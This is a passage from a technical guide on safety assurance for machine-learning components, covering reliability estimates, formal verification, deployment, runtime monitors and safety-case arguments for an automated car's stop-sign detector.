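| Fog | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | | | 0.38% |

If the manufacturer sells the car in a region where 5% of signs are seen in fog and 86% in clear weather, the overall failure rate rises to about 1.2%. The manufacturer can calculate this without repeating the tests, as long as the failure rate in each condition stays the same.

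Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, develop this idea for classifiers, with far smaller regions than "fog" or "rain". They estimate the probability λ that the model misclassifies the next input:

λ = Σ wᵢ · λᵢ,

where wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability of a misclassification within that cell. The method has four steps.

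1. **Divide the input space into cells.** The cells must be smaller than the gap between examples of different classes, so that everything in a cell should have the same true label.
2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** This distribution is called the operational profile, and the method estimates it from the data collected so far.
3. **Estimate the failure rate in each cell.** A program generates many slight variations of an input and counts the wrong answers. It needs no new labels, because the variations share the label of the original.
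4. **Add up the weighted rates.** The uncertainty of the separate estimates gives an upper bound on λ.

In the paper's simplest example, each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and the possible inputs form a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The estimate of λ is 0.4891%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. An assessor can check such a bound in a minute with a calculator. Here, putting the published variance into the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 0.88% instead. The column headed "variance" most likely contains standard deviations, in which case 0.4899% is correct.

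Images have far too many possible cells to test every one, so the method compresses each image to a few numbers, estimates the operational profile from those numbers, and tests only a sample of cells.

### The case studies and their limits

The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and returns to a dock. Its camera software uses a YOLO detector to recognise six objects, such as pipes and oil barrels. Dong and colleagues trace how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment, then estimate λ for two versions of the detector. The developers trained the second version on images altered to mislead it, a method called adversarial training. This reduced its mAP on test images from 0.92 to 0.85 but also reduced the estimated λ.

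They repeated the comparison with a real wheeled robot that detects five kinds of sign, including stop signs. Adversarial training reduced mAP from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. Neither study shows that a detector is safe enough. For the underwater vehicle, they suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators as the target, but acknowledge that there may be too little data on their record.

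The method relies on seven stated assumptions, and several are hard to defend for road images. The collected data must represent actual use, but developers often balance their data on purpose. If a cell contains no labelled example, the method treats the model's majority answer as correct, so a model that is consistently wrong there looks perfect. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that the cell estimates are independent is hard to justify. They cover only classification and leave position, timing and tracking to future work.

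Assuming that all variations within a cell are equally likely can also make a large difference. On CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs, the ordinary model misclassified 8.5% of the test images, but its estimated λ was 31.5%. For the adversarially trained model, the figures were 16.3% and 9.7%. If the test images represent actual use, the error rate on them already estimates λ, so the two figures for each model should be close. The generated variations probably cause the gap, because they include noise that a camera may never produce. The choice between the two models therefore depends on how realistic that noise is.

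The method is more convincing when there are few inputs. For a decision tree that uses 11 measurements to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients, the method's estimate matched the result from 100,000 random samples. For the stop-sign detector, the simple weighted table is easier to defend because a reviewer can check every number in it. With either approach, it is useful to count only the frame in which an object first appears, as Dong and colleagues do, so that successive tests come closer to being independent.

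### What a formal proof establishes

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tried, while formal verification can prove that every input in a range X gives an output in a range Y. A verification tool may prove this, find a counterexample (an input in X that gives an output outside Y), or run out of time without an answer.

Many tools work as in this small example. Suppose a network computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and the tool has to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the tool can first conclude only that y is at most 2. It then splits the range at zero. For negative x the first term is zero, and for positive x the second term is zero, so y is at most 1 in both halves, which completes the proof. In a large network, thousands of neurons may need such a split, and each split can double the number of cases.

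The historical example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that gives steering advice to unmanned aircraft. Researchers used solvers of this general kind on a neural-network version of it and, according to Hawkins and colleagues, verified that the regions where the network gives an alert are uniform and contain no inconsistent alerts. Another tool, DeepSafe, found whole regions where the advice was always "weak left".

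ACAS Xu suits formal verification because the network is small and has only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. A safety engineer can write "whenever the other aircraft is this far away and this slow, the network shall not order a turn", which is already close to a formal property. Someone still has to justify the translation into a formula, because the proof covers only the formula. If the engineer meant the requirement to hold on any heading but the formula fixes the heading, the proof does not cover most encounters.

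### Why small pixel changes say little about rain

For an image classifier, the usual formal property is *local robustness*. It takes one photograph x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and states that the label stays the same for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*, then label(x′) = label(x).

This is mathematically convenient, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof with ε = 0.06 gives the user little information about rain. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change of 0.06 is about 15 steps. A bright streak of rain across a dark sign can change a pixel by 100 steps, so the rainy photograph lies outside the range of the proof. Most of the images inside the range show the original sign with faint speckle, which is not a condition in MLR2. The proof also covers only this one photograph, and the model's label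 for it has to be right in the first place. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every image "dog", which is perfectly robust but useless.

A better approach is to vary the weather instead of the pixels. A simple model of fog mixes every pixel with grey:

x′ᵢ = (1 − ε) · xᵢ + ε · g,

where g is the grey of the fog. Now there is only one variable, and a proof for ε from 0 to 0.3 covers every fog level in between. Paterson and colleagues suggest a tool called DeepCert for this. For each image in the verification set, it can prove that no fog below a certain level changes the classification. For the accuracy of the detector's boxes, they would use a separate method.

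Their illustrative graph shows mAP falling below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5. This result differs from the proof because a detector with an mAP just above 0.90 already gets some signs wrong. The team also has to convert 0.5 into visibility in metres before it can argue that the car will rarely meet such fog. Real fog hides distant signs more than near ones, which the simple formula above doesn't include. Paterson and colleagues also want to show that the detector is no worse in fog than a highly competent human driver, which would require testing human drivers.

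### What the tools can handle now

The best public guide to neural-network verification tools is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the seventh for July 2026 in Lisbon. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, with a limit of six hours per set. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines calculated bounds with splitting, as in the small example above.

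| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

A problem set can include networks that the tools fail to verify, so the last row doesn't show that every property of a network with 138 million parameters can be proved. Some of the problems in that row change only a single pixel. Only two of the seven tools entered the traffic sign set. The vision transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, yet even their problems allow each pixel to change by just 1/255. Paterson and colleagues conclude that formal verification does not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

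Some of the competition's problems reduce the number of inputs in a way a road-sign team could copy. In these problems, one network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The tool verifies the two networks together, so the property is about distance and only five inputs vary. However, the proof covers only images that the first network can generate.

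A tool may report "verified" without having proved anything. One competition entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling, and Kaulen and colleagues list its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has an optional method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such simple test for a claim that no counterexample exists, so it is worth checking that claim with a second tool.

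The proof must also apply to the network in the car. In some competition entries, the outputs a tool listed for its counterexample differed from those the organisers' software calculated. Similarly, a car's computer may use less precise arithmetic than the verification tool, which can change results near a decision boundary. Proofs of this kind cover a single pass through the network. Sasaki and colleagues describe a separate 2026 competition for closed loops, in which a network controls a moving system and its outputs affect its later inputs. In AMLAS, the Stage 6 integration tests cover that behaviour.

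### Choosing between tests and proofs

The choice between proof and testing depends mainly on the inputs. If there are few inputs and each has a physical meaning, as in ACAS Xu, the team should try to prove the critical properties and use tests to check that the formal model matches the real component. For a camera-based detector, tests will have to provide most of the evidence. A proof is worth adding where one measurable quantity matters, such as fog or brightness, and a tool can handle the network. Some properties need neither, such as whether clinicians can interpret the maps that DeepMind's retinal system draws. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking this by showing clinicians the maps without the diagnosis.

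Using both testing and formal verification helps because a counterexample from formal verification shows the verifiers exactly where to test next. But if the counterexample is an altered verification image, the developers should get only a description of the failure, as they should after a failed test.

| Evidence | What an assessor should ask |
|---|---|
| Tests | How many different signs and places do the images show? Who chose the pass mark, and was it before the first test? How often has the team repeated the tests after changing the model? Which combinations have no images? |
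| Weighted failure rates | Where do the weights come from? How much does the result change if fog is three times as common? Who decided the true label where there was no labelled data? |
| Proofs | What does the property mean in metres, seconds or weather? For how many images did the tool succeed, fail or run out of time? Does the tool guarantee its answers? Is this exactly the network that will run in the car? |

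The number of undecided cases matters most when a team reports only its successes. If a tool proves robustness to fog for 400 images, finds counterexamples for 50 and runs out of time on 550, the statement "no failure in 400 verified images" is true but misleading. The undecided images are probably harder than the 400, and the team should list them as open in [Z] until someone has tested them.

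## Stage 6: deploying the component and monitoring it in use

The model that runs in the car usually differs a little from the one that passed Stage 5. Engineers convert it for the car's computer, feed it images from the car's own camera and send its output to software that the verifiers may never have used. In version 1, the team integrates the model and plans for its mistakes in Activity 15, tests the integrated system in Activity 16, and fills in the deployment argument pattern in Activity 17.

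### Activity 15: what changes on the way into the car

Hawkins and colleagues expect integration to take several steps, from the computing hardware to a subsystem and then to the complete system. Numerical precision often changes at the start. Developers usually train a model with 32-bit numbers, but a small computer runs faster with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so engineers *quantise* the model, which means rounding its values to a coarser scale. For 8-bit integers, a value x becomes

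x̂ = s · clip(round(x / s), −127, 127),

where s is the step size and "clip" cuts off anything outside the range. If s is 1/127, the available values run from −1 to 1 in steps of about 0.0079. A weight of 0.013 then becomes 0.0157, which is 21% too large.

In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the team develops the detector in TensorFlow, but the car's computer needs TensorFlow Lite, which stores the weights at lower precision. The team therefore repeats the verification activities on the car's hardware to check that the component still meets SR1 to SR3 with the converted model, which the European aviation regulator EASA would call the inference model.

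The detector in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) lost 0.2% to 0.4% in accuracy with 16-bit numbers and 3% to 5% with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the field pilot used the 16-bit version. A loss of 3% to 5% could push a stop-sign detector that scored 0.93 below its minimum of 0.90. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), the 8-bit version of a small YOLO detector ran more slowly than the original and detected nothing, for reasons the study did not identify.

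Converting a model to lower precision can also change how sensitive it is to corrupted images, which is harder to notice than a total failure. *CrowdCC* (2026) measured how much worse crowd-counting models performed on corrupted images. Across 104 comparisons, 16-bit conversion changed this loss by a median of 0.04 percentage points and 8-bit conversion by 1.91. The 8-bit versions were less sensitive to corruption in 60 comparisons and more sensitive in 44, so a team has to repeat the fog and rain tests for MLR2, as well as the test of overall performance, instead of allowing a fixed margin.

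The repeat tests need to run on the exact hardware used in deployment. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) compared 8-bit models on seven classes of hardware, using the same model and step sizes each time, and found that the numerical outputs differed. Comparing the original and converted models sign by sign is also useful, because the average can stay the same even if the converted model misses 20 signs that the original found and finds 20 that the original missed.

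Hardware also affects latency. The Stage 2 example assumed that the car reacts instantly, which left ten useful frames between 80 metres and the last safe braking point. If the brakes respond 200 milliseconds after a frame is captured, the car travels four metres in that time and only seven useful frames remain. The team needs to check the worst-case delay as well as the average. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a vehicle control loop whose worst-case execution time has to stay within its limit in every scenario. They also warn that sensor data from an external network may arrive too late. If the hardware is too slow for the model, the team may have to develop a smaller one.

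The images may also differ from those used in development. A model trained on pixel values from 0 to 1 will give useless answers if the car's software sends values from 0 to 255. A tinted windscreen or a lower camera position causes errors that are harder to spot. The team can look for such differences by recording the model's inputs during a drive in the production car and comparing them with the development data.

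### Recording expected errors in [DD]

The team uses the internal test and verification results to predict how the model will fail, and records the predictions in the erroneous behaviour log [DD]. Engineers then design a response to each error. The log also covers faulty inputs, whether they come from sensor noise, a complex environment or an attacker. An invented entry for the stop-sign detector:

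When a hedge hides half of a stop sign, the detector can miss the sign in eight or more successive frames, and the car may then pass it without braking. The verifiers saw such misses in 6 of 140 approaches to half-hidden signs. If the sign is permanent, the car still brakes because the map gives the sign's position. There is no protection yet for temporary signs, and the safety engineer is considering a lower speed limit near roadworks.

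Version 1 uses the same log for errors that the system detects in operation. Keeping these entries separate from the predicted errors helps, because an unpredicted error suggests that the earlier analysis missed something.

### What to monitor

Version 1 requires the system to monitor the key assumptions about the system and its environment, as well as the model's outputs and internal states. It also suggests comparing inputs with the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use a similar division and try it on a system that finds the runway during landing:

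- **Operational design domain monitoring** checks that conditions such as visibility and speed are within the limits of the design.
- **Out-of-distribution monitoring** rejects inputs that differ too much from the training data. SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, has a detector of this kind.
- **Out-of-model-scope monitoring** looks for anomalies in the model's outputs or internal states, such as a sign that jumps across the road between two frames.

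A car needs more than one kind of monitor. A stop sign in front of a brick wall at noon meets every listed operating condition, but the image may still be unlike anything in the training data. An out-of-distribution monitor may not flag fog that resembles the training data, even when the car is driving too fast for it. A simple check on the outputs also has limits. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) acknowledges that a monitor simpler than the main perception system can detect only some of its errors, and concentrates on dangerous errors in position and speed.

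False alarms also limit what a monitor can do. At 15 frames per second, the detector processes 54,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly reacts to one frame in 1,000 would interrupt the drive 54 times an hour. Most monitors therefore have to wait for several suspicious frames before reacting, which delays their response.

The next table applies this to the stop-sign detector. The trigger values are illustrative.

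| Assumption | Monitor | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs are visible from 80 metres | Visibility estimate from lidar | Below 100 metres | Slow down until the car can detect a sign and stop within the visible distance |
| The car approaches at 45 mph or less | Wheel speed | Above 45 mph on a road that may have stop signs | Limit the speed |
| Each result arrives within 67 ms | Timer outside the detector | Three late results in a row | Slow down and use the map; stop in a safe place if the delay continues |
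| The lens is clean | Sharpness of each part of the image | A tenth of the image blurred for 2 seconds | Wash the lens; if that fails, slow down and ask the driver to take over |
| Images resemble the development data | Out-of-distribution score | Over its limit in 8 of 15 frames | Approach every junction as if it had a stop sign; save the images |
| The detector finds ordinary signs | Comparison with the map | A mapped sign still unreported at 70 metres | Brake for the mapped sign; record the miss |

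*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that each entry also specify how often the signal updates, the deadline for the response and who has the authority to resolve the event. Setting a deadline can show that a monitor is too slow. At 45 mph, the car travels 40 metres in the two seconds that the lens monitor needs, so this monitor can't make an approach safe once it has begun. Monitors can also fail, for example because a threshold is wrong or the information is out of date. Fog affects lidar too, so the team has to test the visibility estimate in fog.

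Often no sensor measures the assumption directly. In the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose operating domain has a maximum rainfall. The car uses its windscreen wipers' rain sensor as a proxy, which is acceptable because the wipers switch to their rapid setting before the rain reaches the limit. They also warn against switching rapidly back and forth at a boundary. To avoid this, the car in the table could slow down when visibility falls below 100 metres and speed up only after it has stayed above 120 metres for 30 seconds.

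### Choosing a response

The software can ignore a brief dropout only for an object it has already detected. For example, when a pedestrian passes behind a parked van, the software can keep the pedestrian in memory for a few frames. The team has to justify the number of frames, because someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 0.9 metres in nine frames.

Degraded operation usually means driving more slowly or using fewer functions. Stopping is not always the safest choice, because a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

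**Handover** to a person takes time. The SACE guidance reports that drivers have needed around 35 seconds to regain stable control of the steering. A car at 45 mph travels 700 metres in that time, so handover is useless for a stop sign 80 metres ahead. It could work for a slow change such as nightfall if the monitor gives a warning well before the light drops below the limit. Drivers who rarely take control also lose practice, and they may override a car that was behaving safely.

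Redundancy adds another source of information or another computer. A second computer running the same model protects against hardware faults, but it will make the same mistakes, such as misreading a half-hidden sign. If the two computers are of different types, their 8-bit results may also differ even when neither is faulty.

### The majority vote and its hidden assumption

Hawkins and colleagues give an example of a system that tolerates errors. A pedestrian detector is 80% accurate, and the system takes the majority result over a series of frames to decide whether a pedestrian is present. They don't give the number of frames or the expected gain.

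Suppose that the model is right in each frame with probability 0.8, independently of the others. For an odd number of frames *n*, the majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · 0.8ᵏ · 0.2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n.

With five frames, this is 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942. The table compares independent errors with two kinds of dependence. In the third column, all frames in a series share the same result half the time and are independent otherwise, so any two frames have a correlation of 0.5. In the last column, the model is right in 95% of frames for three quarters of pedestrians but in only 35% for the rest, perhaps because of dark clothing. Average accuracy in a single frame is 80% in all three cases.

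| Frames in the vote | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | One pedestrian in four is hard to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% | 80.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 79.3% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 89.8% | 77.8% |

With independent errors, voting over nine frames reduces the error rate from 20% to 2%. With a correlation of 0.5, the error rate cannot fall below 10%, however many frames the system uses. If the correlation were 1, voting would have no effect.

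In the last column, voting over many frames makes the system worse. A single frame finds a hard pedestrian 35% of the time, but a majority of nine does so only 17% of the time, because the model misses that person in most frames and so the majority is usually a miss. Requiring fewer detections before the system reacts would work better for such pedestrians, but it would cause more false alarms.

Voting also causes delay. Fifteen frames take a second. A car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in that time, but the stop-sign example has only 13 metres to spare.

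The team can test the vote directly by running it on recorded approaches and counting how often it is wrong. It should do this separately for each important condition. Salay and colleagues let the formula that links frame errors to sequences of errors vary with the conditions because rain, for instance, may cause a run of position errors.

### Activity 16: testing the integrated system

The operational scenarios [EE] describe realistic sequences of events that the system may meet, including its interactions with people and other equipment. For the stop-sign detector, they could include a temporary sign at roadworks, a sign that applies only to a motorway exit, and a lens that gets dirty as the vehicle approaches a sign. The team runs the scenarios and records the integration results [FF].

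Version 1 calls for testing against the system safety requirements [A], but the claim in the deployment argument is about the requirements allocated to the component [E]. It is safest to record both whether the car stopped comfortably and whether the detector met SR1 to SR3, because a car may stop correctly when the detector missed the sign but the map contained it.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
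|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the whole car reacts to rare or dangerous events, including repeated and deliberately clustered errors | How real sensors behave, unless the team has validated the simulator |
| Hardware in the loop (real components connected to a simulated environment) | Timing, numerical precision and reactions to faults on the real computer | The effects of any part that is still simulated, such as the road surface |
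| Shadow deployment (the new system runs in real traffic while a stable one keeps control) | Performance on real roads and real images without added risk | What would have happened after the new system braked or steered |
| Supervised trial | The behaviour of the complete system, with an expert ready to intervene | Performance without the expert, or events too rare to occur during the trial |

Hawkins and colleagues prefer testing on the real target system or with hardware in the loop wherever possible. They warn that results in simulation can differ greatly from those on a physical robot, partly because simulators often neglect sensor noise such as lidar reflections. Their example compares a robot mapping its surroundings in the simulator Gazebo with a physical TurtleBot. For supervised trials, they suggest test drivers on closed tracks, or a six-month hospital trial of a retinal diagnosis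 system in which clinicians make the final decisions.

Shadow deployment can provide useful evidence with moderate effort. At 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, a car passes 598 signs in about 3,000 miles. That is enough to exclude a 0.5% miss rate, as long as the signs are all different and the detector misses none. Someone still has to search the recordings for signs that are missing from both the detector's output and the map. The other methods are needed for rare combinations of conditions, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and darkness.

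### Evidence that the component stays safe

The deployment argument in version 1 includes a claim that the component continues to meet its safety requirements during operation. This claim has two parts, that the design copes with predicted errors and that the behaviour observed in use continues to satisfy the requirements. The guidance develops the design part into claims about monitoring and response. It says a complete safety case would need an argument and evidence for the whole operation claim, and refers the reader to York's online Body of Knowledge. That resource includes *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, a page by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson that treats deployment as the fourth stage of the ML lifecycle.

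SACE does not fill this gap either, because its activities all take place before deployment and it explicitly excludes operational safety management. A team that follows both methods still has to decide for itself what to measure in use, who reviews the results, and what result would lead to withdrawing the component.

For the stop-sign detector, a simple measure is the share of mapped signs that it misses. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles a year and together pass about 38,000 stop signs a week. If the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 1%, weekly misses would rise from about 190 to about 380, and the manufacturer would soon notice. But the map contains few temporary signs, so the measured miss rate could be very low while the detector failed at roadworks. The manufacturer therefore also needs people to check a random sample of recordings.

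Paterson and colleagues give operation more attention in the 2025 article. They distinguish *online monitoring* from *offline monitoring*. Online monitoring checks the component's performance during use and may trigger a switch to another component or mode. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that could make the requirements unsuitable. For example, using an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

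The article also reorganises the stage. The team now records its deployment assumptions, such as the hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs, and checks the real platform against them before testing. It also writes a test plan with the expected results. This edition labels the platform specification [EE] and the validation report [FF]. It has no separate erroneous behaviour log, although a team would be wise to keep one. Paterson and colleagues still list monitoring throughout a component's life as an open question and plan to extend AMLAS to cover it.

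### Estimating confidence while the system runs

A monitor usually reports only whether a limit has been exceeded. *CUBICS* (2026) criticises this because a safety argument about failure rates requires knowing how much the probability of failure has changed. It adds that the system's information about its current conditions, such as whether it is raining, may be uncertain.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) try to calculate a live confidence score for the object detector in an automated valet parking system. They first trace the causes of a collision with a pedestrian and turn them into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. The network combines how complete the data is, how adequate the testing was, the current conditions and the model's uncertainty. They estimate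 the model's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers vary. When the car's sensors detect rain, the network updates the probability that the detector is working safely.

The score is only as reliable as its inputs, and experts supply many of the initial probabilities. The paper measures data completeness as the share of samples that show relevant scenarios, so a data set with 1,000 copies of one relevant scene would score 100%. The paper also uses simulation results to refine the limits of the operating domain, but some of the printed rules conflict. With the other conditions equal, one rule places a car at 60 km/h in dry weather outside the domain and another places it inside. Adding an upper speed limit to the first rule would remove the contradiction, but the car would then be outside the domain at 50 km/h and inside it again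 at 60. A team should check such rules by hand before using the score to decide whether the car may continue.

### Updates

The team has to repeat Stage 6 for every update to the component. If only the computer or a software library changes, the team may be able to keep the training evidence, but it has to check the new platform and repeat the integration tests. If the model changes, the team also needs new results from Stages 4 and 5, and it may have to change the monitors' thresholds because the new model's internal states and confidence scores can differ.

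The manufacturer can reduce the risk of an update by running the new version in shadow mode first and then releasing it to a small number of cars. It also needs to track which version each car runs, since misses by the old version are weak evidence of how well the new one performs. Recordings from the fleet are a good source of data for the next model, as long as the developers and the verifiers receive separate recordings.

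## Building and reviewing the safety argument

By the end of Stage 6, the team has completed six arguments, which together form one safety case. Its top claim, G1.1, is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.

### How the six patterns join

The number of each claim starts with the number of its stage. In outline, version 1 of the argument looks like this:

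- **G1.1** The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements.
  - **G2.1** The requirements are satisfied in the development of the model.
    - **G2.3** The ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones.
    - **G2.2** The model satisfies the ML safety requirements. *The data argument (G3.1) and the learning argument (G4.1) attach here, at assurance claim points.*
      - **G5.1** This ML safety requirement is satisfied. *One copy for each requirement.*
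  - **G6.1** The requirements are still satisfied after deployment.
    - **G6.2** They are satisfied when the component is integrated.
    - **G6.3** They continue to be satisfied in operation.

G2.1 depends on G2.2, that the model meets its requirements, and G2.3, that those requirements are the right ones. G2.2 leaves out some allocated requirements, such as the 67 ms deadline. The team records the omission in justification J2.1 and covers the deadline in the deployment argument.

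Each ML safety requirement gets its own copy of the verification pattern. The published stop-sign example has two requirements, MLR1 and MLR2, so it needs two copies. This keeps the argument tidy, but it puts all 1,728 combinations of conditions in MLR2 under one claim. If the team wrote a separate requirement for each of the 21 values in MLR2, such as heavy fog or minor damage, each value would have its own branch, and a reviewer could immediately see which ones lacked evidence.

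| Pattern → completed argument | Top claim | Strategy | Main subclaims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping [F] → [G] | G1.1: the component satisfies its allocated requirements | Argue over development and deployment | G2.1 and G6.1 | None of its own |
| Requirements [I] → [K] | G2.1: the requirements are satisfied in development | Argue over the ML safety requirements, then over each type | G2.3: valid translation; G2.2: model satisfies them (G2.4 performance, G2.5 robustness) | [J] for G2.3 |
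| Data [R] → [T] | G3.1: the data is sufficient | Argue over the data requirements, then over each type | G3.2: the data requirements are sufficient; G3.3: the data meets them (G3.4 to G3.7) | [M] for G3.2; [S] for G3.3 |
| Learning [W] → [Y] | G4.1: the development of the model is sufficient | Argue over internal testing and the development approach | G4.2: the model passes internal tests; G4.3: type, parameters and process are appropriate | [X] for G4.2; [U] for G4.3 |
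| Verification [BB] → [CC] | G5.1: one ML safety requirement is satisfied | Argue over tests, proofs or both | G5.2: independence; G5.3: tests; G5.4: proofs | [AA] for G5.2; [Z] for G5.3 and G5.4 |
| Deployment [GG] → [HH] | G6.1: the requirements still hold after deployment | Argue over integration and operation | G6.2: integration; G6.3: operation | [FF] for G6.2; design evidence on the errors in [DD] for G6.3 |

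### Why data and learning attach at the side

Evidence about the data and the training affects how much a reader should trust the test results beyond the cases that the verifiers tried. It can't show that a requirement is met, because even a careful team can train a model that misses stop signs. Hawkins and colleagues compare this with conventional software, where assessors want assurance about the development process as well as the tests.

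In the requirements pattern, the context for G2.2 is the model [V] and the three data sets [N], [O] and [P]. Each is marked with a black square, called an assurance claim point, where the learning argument or the data argument attaches. If a reviewer finds that the developers had seen a third of the verification images, the test score and everything drawn beneath G2.2 stay the same, but the score is much weaker evidence. This layout is also why the internal test results [X] belong in the learning argument. A team that uses them to support G5.1 loses the independence that G5.2 is about.

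These side arguments are easy to forget because the main argument looks complete without them, and some no longer appear in the diagram. The 2020 forerunner by Picardi and colleagues had six assurance claim points, covering the requirements, the operating environment, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification evidence. AMLAS moves the requirements and the verification evidence into the main argument and keeps points for the model and the data, which leaves the operating environment without an argument. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that confidence arguments for the environment description and the other context of G1.1 may be appropriate, but leave them out to keep the diagram clear.

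A stop-sign team should add this claim back, since everything else depends on [B]. Picardi and colleagues supply a small pattern for this: "{Activities} ensure {Desiderata} for {Artefact}", with a subclaim for each desired property. For [B], the claim could be that expert review, accident records and 5,000 miles of recorded driving ensure that the description is complete, accurate and up to date. The subclaim on completeness might cite the absence of new conditions in the last 1,000 miles. If the recordings were made in summer, a reviewer will notice that they could not have included snow.

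### One branch filled in

The next table follows one branch from G1.1 to the test results, using the wording of the 2025 diagrams. The documents and results are invented, except for the title of the system report, which Paterson and colleagues use as an example. The branch uses a stricter form of SR1, based on the Stage 2 calculation. This version requires the component to report stop signs in time for a comfortable stop and to miss at most one in 200. The matching ML safety requirement, called MLR3 here, is the one suggested in Stage 2 for the whole approach to a sign. It requires detections in at least five of the ten useful frames, with a probability of failure below 0.005 per sign.

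| Element | Blank in the pattern | What fills it |
|---|---|---|
| G1.1 | {ML component} | The stop-sign detector, release 3.2 |
| C1.1 [B] | {Description of operational environment} | Environment description 4.0: UK roads, approach at up to 45 mph |
| C1.2 [C] | {Description of system and system architecture} | System and architecture report 2.04 |
| C1.3 [D] | {ML component description} | Detector description 1.3: frames in, boxes and labels out |
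| C1.4 [E] | {System safety requirements allocated to ML component} | SR1 (stricter form), SR2 and SR3 |
| A1.1 | None | The assumption that the car's safety process identified the right requirements; the car's own safety case has to support it |
| S1.1, G2.1 | None | The text stays as printed |
| C2.1 [H] | {ML safety requirements} | MLR1 to MLR3, issue 5 |
| J2.1 | {Justification for the development of the ML safety requirements} | One missed sign per 1,000 miles and 200 signs over that distance give 0.005 per sign; the deployment argument covers the 67 ms deadline |
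| G2.3, J2.2, Sn2.1 [J] | {Rationale for the validation approach}, {Requirements validation results} | Simulated approaches with clustered misses at the permitted rate, because expert review would not catch a wrong number |
| C2.2 [V] | {ML model} | The exact weights file, with its checksum |
| C2.3 [N], [O], [P] | {ML data} | Development data 6, internal test data 3, verification data 2 |
| G2.4, C2.4 | {ML performance safety requirements} | MLR1 and MLR3 |
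| G5.1 | {ML safety requirement} | The text of MLR3 |
| J5.1 | {Justification for the verification approach} | Tests only, because no available tool can handle this network over a whole approach |
| G5.2, Sn5.1 [AA] | {Verification data justification} | Access records for [P]; the verifiers wrote their own scoring program |
| G5.3, C5.1 [P] | {Verification data} | 2,000 approaches to 2,000 different signs on randomly chosen routes |
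| G5.9, Sn5.1 [AA] | {Verification data justification} | How the team drew the routes, and which conditions are rare in them |
| G5.5, Sn5.2 [Z] | {Test results} | Three missed signs in 2,000; with 95% confidence, the miss rate is below 0.39% |
| G5.6 | No evidence in the pattern | Open until the team repeats the test on the car's computer |

Each entry names a version because a reference to "the verification results" would still look correct after the developers had retrained the model, but would then describe a different detector. The entry for J5.1 also commits the team to the checkable claim that no tool can do the job, which a justification such as "Testing is industry practice" would not do.

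This branch covers only missed signs. False detections and position errors need their own branches. The copy of the verification pattern for MLR2 is under G2.5.

### Gaps and wrong labels

A team that fills every blank in version 1 still doesn't have a complete safety case, because Hawkins and colleagues say that two claims in the verification pattern are "not developed further". The first, G5.6, is that the test platform is representative of the platform in the car. The second, G5.8, is that the formal model represents the learned model and its environment. The 2025 article keeps both claims but names no evidence for either.

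For G5.6, the team can cite the tests it repeats on the car's own computer in Stage 6. G5.8 takes more work. Version 1 refers to an earlier generic argument by Habli and Kelly for justifying formal analysis, and the team could sensibly start there. For the stop-sign detector, the argument would have to settle at least the two doubts raised in Stage 5, about the arithmetic on the car's computer and the realism of the fog formula.

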